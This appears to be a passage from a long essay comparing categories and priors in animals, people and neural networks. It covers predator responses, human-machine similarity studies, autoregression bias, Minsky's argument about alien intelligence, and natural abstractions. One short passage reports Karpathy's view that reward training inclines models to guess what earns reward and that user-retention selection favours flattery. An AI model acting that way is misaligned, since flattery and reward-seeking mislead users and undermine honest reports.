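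If the system evolved to protect people from danger, a threat should make them detect more agents. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this in a series of experiments published in 2019. They made participants feel threatened and then measured, for example, how readily the participants saw a human figure in moving dots. The results gave little support to the prediction. The betting experiment by Efferson, McKay and Fehr also found no effect when its wording suggested an unseen agent.

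Expectation seems to matter more. In another experiment from 2019, Marc Andersen and colleagues asked people to look for beings in a virtual forest. Those who expected to meet one were much more likely to report a being that wasn't there. Poor visibility also increased false alarms, but by much less. Andersen and colleagues point out that religion may cause some of the experiences that are supposed to explain it. A person whose community says that spirits live in the forest will expect to meet them, and so will sometimes think they have met one.

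Comparisons between believers and non-believers have given mixed results. Tapani Riekki and colleagues found in 2013 that religious people, and people who believed in the paranormal, were more likely to see faces in photographs of scenery and objects. Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan found that same year that a tendency to see human qualities in things predicted belief in the paranormal but not belief in God. Neither study can show whether a habit of seeing agents leads to belief or results from it.

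An inherited habit of seeing agents also can't explain why people believe in some gods and not in others. Will Gervais and Joseph Henrich call this the *Zeus problem*. Zeus is just as easy to imagine as he was in ancient Greece, but hardly anyone worships him now. They argue that people believe in the gods that others around them visibly take seriously. Neil Van Leeuwen and Michiel van Elk argue that people first learn from their culture that spirits exist, and then take a strange noise at night as a sign that a particular spirit has visited them. Predators may have made people more likely to notice the noise, but there is little evidence that they are the reason people believe in spirits.

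### When the predators disappear

Inherited responses to predators can fade, and researchers can estimate how long they last by studying animals whose predators have gone. The psychologist Richard Coss has studied California ground squirrels, which rattlesnakes commonly prey on. Some populations have lived where rattlesnakes are rare or absent for an estimated 70,000 to 300,000 years. They have lost much of their resistance to rattlesnake venom but still recognise snakes and behave cautiously around them. Arctic ground squirrels, whose ancestors have lived without snakes for about three million years, seem to have lost most of their specific defences against them.

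The difference between venom resistance and snake recognition makes sense if selection removes a defence faster when it uses more energy or time. A body presumably has to produce the proteins that protect it from venom whether or not a snake bites. The ability to recognise snakes may use very little energy in a place without any, because nothing triggers it. General wariness is a greater burden, because an animal that runs from everything that approaches loses feeding time every day, and where there are no predators every flight is a false alarm.

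In 2014, William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland compared 66 species of lizard and found that those on islands let a person come closer before they fled. The further the island was from the mainland, the closer the person could get. In a 2015 study of Aegean wall lizards on Greek islands, Kinsey Brock and colleagues found that the lizards generally fled later on islands with fewer kinds of predator. Among populations cut off from places rich in predators, those isolated for longer fled later still. The lizards' readiness to shed their tails when grabbed depended only on which predators were there now, so two defences against the same predators can fade at different rates.

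Animals can regain some lost responses to predators, but not always enough to escape them. Marine iguanas in the Galápagos lived almost without predators for 5 to 15 million years, until people brought cats and dogs about 150 years ago. In 2007, Thomas Rödl and colleagues chased iguanas that had never met such predators and found no rise in the stress hormone corticosterone. After some experience of being chased, the iguanas' hormone levels did rise, and they fled sooner, but still far too late to have escaped a dog.

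Marsupials can keep their defences for very different lengths of time after their predators disappear. Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island in Australia have lived without large mammalian predators for about 9,500 years, but Daniel Blumstein and colleagues reported in 2000 that they still became more watchful when they saw a model fox or cat. They didn't react this way to recorded predator sounds, although it isn't clear that their ancestors ever did. Eagles still hunt on the island, and Blumstein suggested that a single remaining predator can preserve defences against others. In support of this, he and his colleagues found that tammars in New Zealand had lost antipredator behaviour after only about 130 years without any predators.

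One population of northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, lost its aversion to the smell of predators even faster. In 2003, conservationists moved some quolls to an Australian island to protect them from poisonous cane toads. The island had no dingoes or cats. Chris Jolly, Jonathan Webb and Ben Phillips later compared the island quolls with quolls from the mainland. Mainland quolls avoided the smell of dingoes and cats, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator. After 13 generations on the island, the quolls there and their captive-born young avoided neither smell. Because both sets of young grew up in captivity, differences in experience are unlikely to explain the result.

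The quolls are hard to reconcile with the idea that an unused response fades slowly because it does no harm. The island population may have lost its aversion to predators partly by chance, because it began with few animals, or the aversion may have reduced survival or reproduction in ways nobody has measured. In either case, we can't assume that every inherited response to predators lasts as long as the ground squirrels' recognition of snakes.

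This uncertainty also affects the comparison between Somalis and Czechs. According to Štolhoferová and colleagues, the ancestors of the Czechs reached Europe about 30,000 years ago, and Central Europe has had almost no dangerous snakes since then. At 25 years per generation, that is about 1,200 generations. The ground squirrels kept their recognition of snakes for far longer than this, while the quolls lost their aversion in about a hundredth of the time. The period is probably shorter for most Czechs, because much of their ancestry comes from people who arrived from the Russian steppes around 4,800 years ago. An inherited fear of snakes could easily have survived in Central Europe, but finding a fear of snakes there is not enough to show that it was inherited.

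## What training leaves in neural networks

Neural networks have no biological ancestors, so their categories and priors must come from other pressures. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy compared these pressures with the ones that shaped animals. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and deal with allies and rivals. Karpathy traces fear, anger and disgust to problems like these. A large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, has never faced these problems. It is trained mostly to imitate text that people wrote.

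Developers then reward the model for solving problems, which Karpathy thinks makes it inclined to guess what kind of task it has been given and what will earn the reward. Companies also test versions on large numbers of users and keep the ones people come back to, which favours flattery.

Karpathy expects language models to have more uneven abilities than animals, because an animal that fails at a task may die, while a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" does not. This contrast is probably too strong, since selection also leaves gaps. Jewel beetles, for example, will court a beer bottle until they die. In the frog simulations, perception became more generally useful when animals had more goals, and more varied training tasks may have a similar effect on models.

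### A small genome and a large network

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a network might not find an animal's solutions even if it faced the animal's problems. The piece accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters, so it holds two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes for the whole genome. The instructions for an entire brain have to fit into that space, which favours short recipes that cover many situations.

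Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the human genome. A network of this size has room for an enormous number of special cases.

The main example is friendship. Human ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them really care about their friends were a simple way to make them look that way. A network trained to produce friendly conversation could instead store a vast number of friendly replies. The same reasoning should apply to categories. A short rule such as "fear thick snakes" would fit easily in a genome, although it misses mambas, which are thin. A network could learn each species separately.

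This argument gives a reason to expect differences, but it doesn't show how large they are. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that gradient descent is also somewhat biased toward simple solutions. Networks that learned from simulated retinal waves developed edge detectors much like those of newborn animals, so the two processes sometimes reach the same result.

### Comparing similarity in people and machines

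Researchers often compare similarity spaces with the *odd-one-out task*, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers can calculate a network's answer from its internal activity. Each picture produces a list of numbers inside the network, called an *embedding*. Researchers can measure how similar two pictures are by multiplying the numbers in the same positions in their embeddings and adding up the results. The pair with the highest total is treated as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

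*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose each picture's embedding has only two, one for how strongly the picture suggests an animal and one for how strongly it suggests a vehicle. The dog might be (3, 0), the canoe (0, 3) and the horse-cart (1, 2).

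| Pair | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and canoe | 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 | 0 |
| Dog and horse-cart | 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 | 3 |
| Canoe and horse-cart | 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 | 6 |

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores a network by how often it picks the same odd one out of three items as people do. Given a canoe, a horse-cart and a dog, the odd one out is the dog, because the canoe and the horse-cart are the most similar pair. Guessing would score 33%. The highest sensible target is below 100%, because people often disagree with one another.

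### Good borders, poor neighbourhoods

Some networks match people closely on where one category ends and another begins, but poorly on which categories are alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Some triplets of images tested the border of a category, some tested fine distinctions within one, and some mixed very different categories.

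Some of the networks were *classifiers*, which learned to give each picture a label that people had chosen. *Self-supervised* networks learned from the pictures alone. Others learned to match pictures with text or to write captions.

On border triplets, a large classifier called ViT-L matched the majority human choice 94% of the time, while a single person matched the majority of the others 89% of the time. But on triplets that mixed very different categories, a smaller classifier called ViT-B scored 36%, barely better than guessing. DINOv2, a self-supervised network of similar size, scored 57%, and a single person scored 62%.

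The training objective probably explains much of this pattern. Training rewards a classifier for separating lizards from everything with a different label, but doesn't directly reward it for placing lizards closer to dogs than to ferns. ViT-B placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then changed the networks' similarity spaces:

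1. They adjusted one network, the "teacher", to match human odd-one-out choices.
2. They used the teacher to sort a large collection of photographs into broad clusters.
3. They drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how alike the teacher took each pair to be.
4. They trained other networks to reproduce those similarities.

After the adjustment, the networks placed lizards closer to other animals. They scored between 66% and 69% on the triplets that mixed very different categories. They could do better than a single person because the majority's choice averages out individual quirks. The networks also became more uncertain about the triplets that took people longer to judge, although nobody had trained them on response times.

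Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose Google models that handle text and images, performed about as well as or slightly better than the better unadjusted image networks, but much worse than the adjusted ones. Both models are now old, so these results don't show how current systems would perform.

### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that texture can mislead image classifiers. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

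When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, it classified images by shape about 81% of the time. Texture no longer predicted the label in the repainted photographs, so relying on it no longer helped. The first network's bias suited its training photographs but failed on images unlike them.

The texture bias is much weaker in some later networks. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and colleagues found that it depended heavily on how researchers cropped and distorted the training pictures. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a network with 22 billion weights classified pictures by shape 87% of the time. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original test, because making a network choose between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it needs either. They removed shape, texture or colour from pictures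 and found that even older classifiers relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. The general claim that networks rely on texture while people rely on shape is therefore out of date.

### What things look like and what they are

Two minds can give the same answer for different reasons. To look for these reasons, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, analyzed 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, drawn from a set of 1,854 objects. They also calculated choices on 20 million triplets for VGG-16, a classifier often used in research on human vision. They then used a statistical procedure to search for a small set of properties that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

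Two raters judged whether each property was mostly about what an object looks like or what it is, without knowing which properties came from people and which from the network. The human properties were mainly about what things are, such as whether they are animals or food. The network's properties were more often about appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or about a mix of appearance and meaning.

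Similarities between pictures in one space correlated moderately (0.55) with those in the other. One of the network's properties seemed to mean "animal", but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. Animals and cages often appear together in photographs or share fine patterns, and either link could help a classifier choose the right label. In many triplets, people and the network picked the same odd one out but relied on different properties.

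CLIP, a network that learns by matching pictures with captions, also relied more on appearance than people did, but less than VGG-16. Captions may reduce this reliance because they often mention things that are hard to see, such as what an object is for. But CLIP differs from VGG-16 in other ways, including the size and variety of its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

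The comparison is also somewhat unfair to VGG-16. A person judging how similar a hammer is to another object can draw on knowing what hammers are for, whereas VGG-16 had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether the part of the human brain that recognises objects also relies mostly on appearance, with knowledge of what the objects are for added later.

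### When context changes the answer

A network with fixed embeddings always picks the same odd one out from the dog, the canoe and the horse-cart. People's choices depend on what else they are looking at, as Tversky found when he changed the countries that people compared with Austria. Suppose a picture of a deer makes animal features count three times as much. The similarity between the dog and the horse-cart rises from 3 to 9, while that between the canoe and the horse-cart stays at 6, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

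Born and colleagues built this kind of reweighting into three networks and tested them on more than 125,000 trials. The table shows how often each network picked the same odd one out as humans did.

| How the network learned | Original | Fitted with context | Already adjusted to people | Adjusted and fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From labels (ViT) | 38.6% | 53.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
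| From pictures and text (SigLIP) | 47.1% | 68.2% | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| From pictures alone (DINOv2) | 53.6% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 68.7% |

The training objective made a large difference in the original models. DINOv2 was 15 percentage points ahead of ViT, much as in the earlier tests with very different categories. But the versions that Muttenthaler and colleagues had adjusted to human judgements were within one point of one another, so the adjustment had almost erased the differences left by the original objectives.

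Some of the improvement in the second column came from fitting the networks to about a million more human judgements, not from context. Without context, the same fitting brought ViT to 46.0%, SigLIP to 58.2% and DINOv2 to 59.0%.

The remaining gain may overstate how much people's similarity spaces shift, because the participants never did an odd-one-out task. They saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers then combined those two with a picture the person had not picked and treated the unpicked picture as the odd one out, though the person had only judged it less like the central picture than the other two. A network could therefore score well by comparing each of the three with the central picture, without changing how it compared them with one another.

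### Six ways of learning about faces

A cleaner test of the training objective is to keep the network's design the same and change only what it learns. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, did this with six versions of VGG-16:

- Two learned to identify individuals, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces.
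- Two learned to compress a picture of a face and then reconstruct it, again with one for each kind of picture.
- One learned to work out the shape, skin, expression, pose and lighting that a computer had used to generate a face.
- One learned to classify photographs of everyday objects.

The researchers asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. All six networks predicted people's judgements roughly equally well when the faces were randomly chosen, computer-generated and seen from the front. Faces that differ in shape tend to differ in colour and texture too, so a network can get the order right using any of these cues.

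The researchers then searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed most. These pairs revealed differences in the networks' performance, as did showing faces from different angles or making them look like real photographs. Across all the tests, three networks did best, with no significant difference between them. One inferred how the computer had generated each face, one identified people in photographs and one classified objects.

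Ignoring accidental details helped each of these networks do its task. A person's identity doesn't change with the lighting, and a network that works out lighting and facial shape separately can distinguish a shadow from a cheekbone. The networks that reconstructed pictures had to reproduce shadows and skin as they appeared, which may be why they did worse overall. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the reconstruction network trained on photographs was among the best on computer-generated faces.

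Training on photographs usually helped, sometimes even when the test faces were computer-generated. But no network came close to the agreement among people, and which network did best depended on the type of face. So similar scores on a random set of pictures are weak evidence that two similarity spaces match, in people as well as machines.

### Categories from words

Text alone can teach a network a good deal about how people sort things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40 language models using 1,049 items, such as robins, chairs and oranges, in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They used an algorithm to group the models' embeddings of these items, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. At each model's best layer, the score averaged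 about 0.55.

The models matched human judgments less well on which members of a category are typical. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model whose space had the same structure would place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

The training objective seems to have mattered more than size. BERT, an early model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, has only 340 million weights but scored 0.60 on categories. It equalled or beat models a hundred times larger that had learned to predict the next word. BERT also did better on typicality, though its correlation of 0.38 is still modest.

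The typicality test used the models' embeddings and didn't ask the models which birds are typical. A model might answer that question well by predicting which birds people call typical, without having a human similarity space. "Robin" and "bird" might not be especially close in its embeddings, for example. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It points out that someone can predict what drunk people say without being drunk. Because the test required access to embeddings, the researchers could not run it on closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

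Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people do, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits you learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Suppose a model places four animals at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line. Putting them in two groups of two gives a complexity of 1 bit, whichever animals go together. If the groups are {0, 1} and {5, 6}, every animal is 0.5 from its group's centre, so distortion is 0.25 and L, the sum of complexity and distortion, is 1.25. If people group the animals as {0, 5} and {1, 6}, distortion is 6.25 and L is 7.25.

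By this measure, the groups found in the models' embeddings were always more efficient than human categories. But the comparison appears to favour the models. The human data are ratings, which don't give items positions, so the distances presumably come from the models' embeddings. The algorithm that formed the models' groups looks for groups with low distortion in those same embeddings, so its groups would probably score better than human categories even if people were perfectly efficient in a similarity space of their own.

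Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, also found only partial agreement between people and models. They asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike, and compared their choices with those of 12 embedding models. Text-only models matched people's choices more often than models that handled both text and pictures. But the text-only models were tested only on comparisons between words, while the others were also tested on comparisons between pictures and words, so the overall scores don't show which kind of training is better.

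### A prior for probable text

Language models also have priors, and predicting text gives them a strong one in favour of common strings of words. Thomas McCoy and his collaborators tried to work out the effects of this pressure before testing for them, a method they took from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, while scrub jays rely less on stored seeds. We would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, and experiments show that they do.

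Language models are trained mainly on autoregression, which means predicting each word of a text from the words before it, using text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore expected models to do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even if the task had nothing to do with probability.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on decoding a shift cipher. To decode a message with a shift of 13, you move every letter back 13 places in the alphabet, wrapping around from A to Z, so J becomes W. The steps are the same for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

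GPT-4 also did better with common tasks than with rare ones. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. When GPT-4 was asked to decode the same sentence with each shift, it correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" for a shift of 13, but "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for a shift of 12. The wrong answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, but most of it has little to do with the coded message.

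Bayes' rule shows how a prior could cause such errors. Suppose a model reads the cipher unreliably, and the coded message is only ten times as probable under the correct answer as under a more ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, the odds of the correct answer are 1/100 × 10, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If both sentences are equally common, the probability is 91%. How common the sentences were would not affect the answer of a model that read the cipher perfectly, because the message could come from only one of them.

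The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. The input's probability mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in the cipher and 11% of improbable ones.

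This prior helps a model predict text, since common strings are more likely to come next. It does harm only when someone uses the model for a task where the answer's frequency is irrelevant. The second vole had a similar problem when it used an exaggerated estimate of danger to decide whether to leave its burrow.

Rewarding a model for solving problems should weaken the effect, and it did when McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview of o1 (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). OpenAI had trained o1 to work through problems step by step before answering. On several rare tasks where earlier models had struggled, o1 did about as well as on the common versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

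But o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write longer hidden reasoning before giving improbable answers. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias might persist because a model that writes out its reasoning is still producing probable text, and because it may also favour lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers.

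These 2024 results describe one early reasoning model. A later model might decode every message in the test correctly and still have a prior for common text, because a prior has little effect on answers when the evidence is clear. Researchers would need harder ciphers to detect the prior, just as they needed harder sorting tasks for o1. They would also have to stop the model from running a decoding program, which could solve the cipher without any judgement about which sentences are probable.

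### Agreement with people who supplied the data

A network whose categories match people's may have learned them from people. Karpathy makes this point about language models, which he considers a new kind of intelligence still rooted in animal intelligence because they absorb human material. The same concern applies to image networks, because people decide what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and choose the labels.

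Agreement between people and a network trained on human data is therefore weak evidence that the world pushes different minds towards the same categories. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that it does. If so, the network might agree with people 90% of the time. If not, it might still agree 80% of the time by copying them. Agreement would then raise our probability only from 50% to 53%. For a network trained without human data, the 80% might fall to 20%, and agreement would raise our probability to 82%. These numbers are invented, but the likelihood ratio will be close to one for agreement from any network that could have copied its answers.

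Disagreement can be more informative. With the same invented figures for a network trained on human data, disagreement would lower the probability from 50% to 33%. If networks trained on human pictures and labels still place lizards near plants, then not every good learner finds the human grouping automatically.

The language results show how easily copying could produce agreement. Shani and colleagues also tested Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that give each word a fixed embedding based on the words that appear near it. These methods matched human categories about as well as modern language models did. People write about robins and sparrows in similar sentences because they already treat them as similar, so a simple method can recover the category from their writing without any contact with birds.

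Labels can't explain all of the agreement between image networks and people. DINOv2 was trained without labels, yet it matched people better than ViT-B on triplets that mixed very different categories. But people had taken the photographs it was trained on, and its developers chose many of them for their resemblance to pictures in existing collections. Choosing pictures that reflect human life isn't enough by itself to produce close agreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset, a collection designed to reflect the objects that matter in human life, had severe difficulty matching human judgements.

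The face experiment provides somewhat better evidence of independent agreement. The network trained to recover the numbers for shape, skin, pose and lighting behind each computer-generated face was among the best at predicting human judgements of similarity, although its training included neither those judgements nor names. The face generator depends on scans of real people, and researchers chose to describe faces by those features. But the scans record how faces vary, not how people compare them, so the network could not simply have copied the judgements it matched.

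Adjusting networks to human judgements also improved their performance on other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave networks one labelled example of each class, the adjusted versions classified new pictures better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons. Human similarity may capture real structure that the original networks had missed. However, people chose the classes in those tests too, so a more human similarity space would help even if the classes were only conventions.

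A stronger test would train a network on pictures that nobody had framed, such as footage from cameras attached to wild animals, without labels, captions or human judgements, and then check where it placed lizards. In the existing experiments, the networks grouped lizards with plants, and moved them to the animals only after learning from human choices.

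## Why very different minds might still reach the same concepts

A network that places lizards near plants has a different similarity space from ours, but it could still share more basic concepts with us, such as number or separate objects. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that intelligent aliens would have these concepts too, because any mind that solves hard problems needs them.

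### Minsky's argument

Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and said that he was making things sound clearer than they were to keep the essay short. In steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. Every problem solver has limited space, time and materials.
2. To manage these limits well, a mind has to represent objects, causes and goals.
3. Minds develop through a search among possible processes, and simple processes turn up before complicated ones.
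4. Some simple ideas have no near rivals. Anything that does a similar job is either the same idea or far more complicated.
5. Minds with separate origins will therefore come upon these same ideas.

He called the need to manage scarce resources the *economics* argument, and the lack of near rivals the *sparseness* argument.

The evidence for sparseness came from Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine moves along a tape one square at a time, and a short table of rules determines what it writes and where it goes next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible machines. Some just stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a row of symbols one longer. A machine can do this with a single rule that tells it to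 write a mark on a blank square and move right. Minsky saw this as a fragment of arithmetic, and concluded that a growing mind would find counting long before it found anything that merely resembled counting.

He also argued that arithmetic can't be changed only slightly. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, their difference, 6, must equal zero, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but a mind that counted this way could not tell six predators from none.

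The experiment covered only tiny machines. A common version with two symbols has 64 possible machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and about 17 million with three. Minsky also decided which behaviours were interesting, and he measured simplicity by the number of rules in a Turing machine. Different things may be simple for a nervous system. Many animals can judge which of two piles of food is larger without counting exactly, so brains do seem to have a useful alternative to counting.

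### From arithmetic to objects, causes and goals

Minsky had no similar experiment for objects, causes and goals. He suspected that these concepts have no close alternatives either, but he argued for them mainly by pointing to their usefulness.

Minsky's best argument concerns objects. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations of them. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never see the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It has to find groups of features that stay together while other things change, which is what Minsky means by objects.

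The argument shows that any learner needs some stable groupings, but not that it needs ours. An animal that filters food from open water might do best by tracking currents and concentrations, which have no sharp edges. These would still be predictable parts of its world, but very unlike stones and leopards.

The case for causes is similar. A mind that wants to change something has to find which of its actions make a difference, and it can't keep track of every small influence. For goals, Minsky relied on the General Problem Solver, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's late-1950s theory of solving problems by choosing actions that replace a large difficulty with smaller ones. He admitted that he could not prove that every intelligent problem solver must work this way, but said that no idea of comparable power was in sight. Neural networks have since solved many hard problems without anyone building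 in symbols for objects, causes or goals, although they may form something similar during training.

Minsky conceded that his arguments might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. He also conceded that sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. And he warned that people are poor judges of which of their concepts are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but depends on very complex machinery in the brain.

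### Shared problems and reused solutions

In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Todd and Miller (2017) reach a similar conclusion from biology. They expect intelligent aliens to have faced some of the same problems as animals on Earth and to have kept traces of the old solutions in their abstract thought.

The main example is search. Living things reproduce locally, so food tends to come in patches on any planet with life. An animal in a patch has to decide when to leave. Suppose a bird finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 6, 4, 2 and 1 in the following minutes, and the next bush is four minutes away.

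| Minutes at each bush | Berries from each bush | Berries per minute, including travel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 22 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 23 | 2.6 |

The bird should leave the patch after three minutes, because a fourth would bring only 2 berries, below its average of 2.9 per minute. Biologists call this rule the *marginal value theorem*. The rule doesn't depend on what the animal is made of or what it eats.

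People seem to search their memories in a similar way. When asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, they typically list several related ones, such as lion, tiger and puma, then switch to another group, such as pets. Todd and Miller report that the timing of these switches fits the theorem.

Either *convergence* or *reuse* could explain this resemblance. In convergence, minds reach the same solution separately because they face the same problem. In reuse, evolution adapts an old solution to a new problem. People might search memory in patches because that works best, or because the brain reuses a method that first evolved for finding food.

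Todd and Miller favour the view that evolution reused older brain systems for new purposes. They cite the psychologist Thomas Hills's proposal that brain systems using the chemical dopamine first guided the search for food and later came to guide attention and planning. They also cite an experiment in which people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial task then stayed longer with each part of a word puzzle. This suggests that the two kinds of search have something in common, but not that one evolved from the other. People may have learned in the first task that rewards came in clumps, and expected the same in the second.

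A better test would use a problem that the old solution fits poorly. Walking to a distant bush takes energy, but moving to an unrelated memory may take almost none. If people still search nearby memories first, reuse would explain it better than convergence. Todd and Miller describe only what would follow if memory worked this way. They also suggest that a species might hoard ideas like food, even though an idea can keep its value when others share it.

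To predict whether an unfamiliar mind will share a solution, we need to know how the solution arose. If the abstract problem alone determines the solution, any mind with that problem may find it. If the solution reuses one to an older problem, another mind will have it only if its ancestors faced that older problem too.

Todd and Miller extend the argument to aversion and signalling. They expect parasites to evolve wherever there is life, so aliens should have something like disgust, which evolution could extend from rotten meat to bad behaviour and perhaps bad ideas. They also suggest that intelligence may have evolved partly as a display to mates, like a peacock's tail. Both proposals are more speculative than the one about search, and the second assumes that aliens reproduce sexually and choose their mates. Todd and Miller limit their claims to minds that evolved naturally, because engineers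 can build a mind without reusing an animal's solutions.

### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the physical world provides many of the concepts minds use. His *natural abstraction hypothesis*, from 2021, combines three claims. The first is that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. The second is that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and the third is that a wide range of other minds would learn roughly the same ones.

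A litre of air in a sealed bottle contains more than 10²² molecules, but collisions quickly scramble the details of how each one is moving. To predict how hard the air will push on the cork in an hour, you need only a few quantities, such as the volume, the number of molecules and their total energy. An alien making the same prediction would need equivalent information, whatever it called temperature and pressure.

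Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and argued that Wentworth's theorems support much less than he claims. The theorems describe which information survives over infinite distances, while real minds deal with finite ones. They also don't show that any actual learner would find this information, or how the learner would store it. Two minds might both track the energy in the bottle but encode it so differently that neither could understand the other.

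They also object that the summary depends on which variables someone uses to describe the system. The ugly duckling theorem raises a similar difficulty, since similarity there depends on which properties count. The bottle example seems convincing partly because physicists have already found good variables for gases. The right variables for a concept such as "friend" are much less clear.

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, minds could still differ. The saltiness of a pool is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but the frog that saw colours tracking only a pool's value found good pools for its eggs without perceiving how salty they were.

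### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test some of these ideas with neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events.

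Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, and this tendency plays much the same role in their argument as sparseness does in Minsky's.

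Convergence is provable for certain networks in an idealised world where every scene has a perfect written description. Suppose lions appear in 2% of scenes and zebras in 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.2% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 1%, that is five times the rate expected by chance. These networks learn similarities that match the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. The ratio would also be five in the written descriptions, so a network trained on text would learn the same similarities as one trained on pictures.

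The proof requires each kind of data to preserve all the information about an event, but real descriptions lose some of it. Huh and colleagues accept that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They also say that their argument doesn't apply to minds built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts. This matches the results of the frog simulations for animals with a single goal.

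To measure how well a vision network and a language model agree, Huh and colleagues did the following:

1. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures that the vision network represented as most similar.
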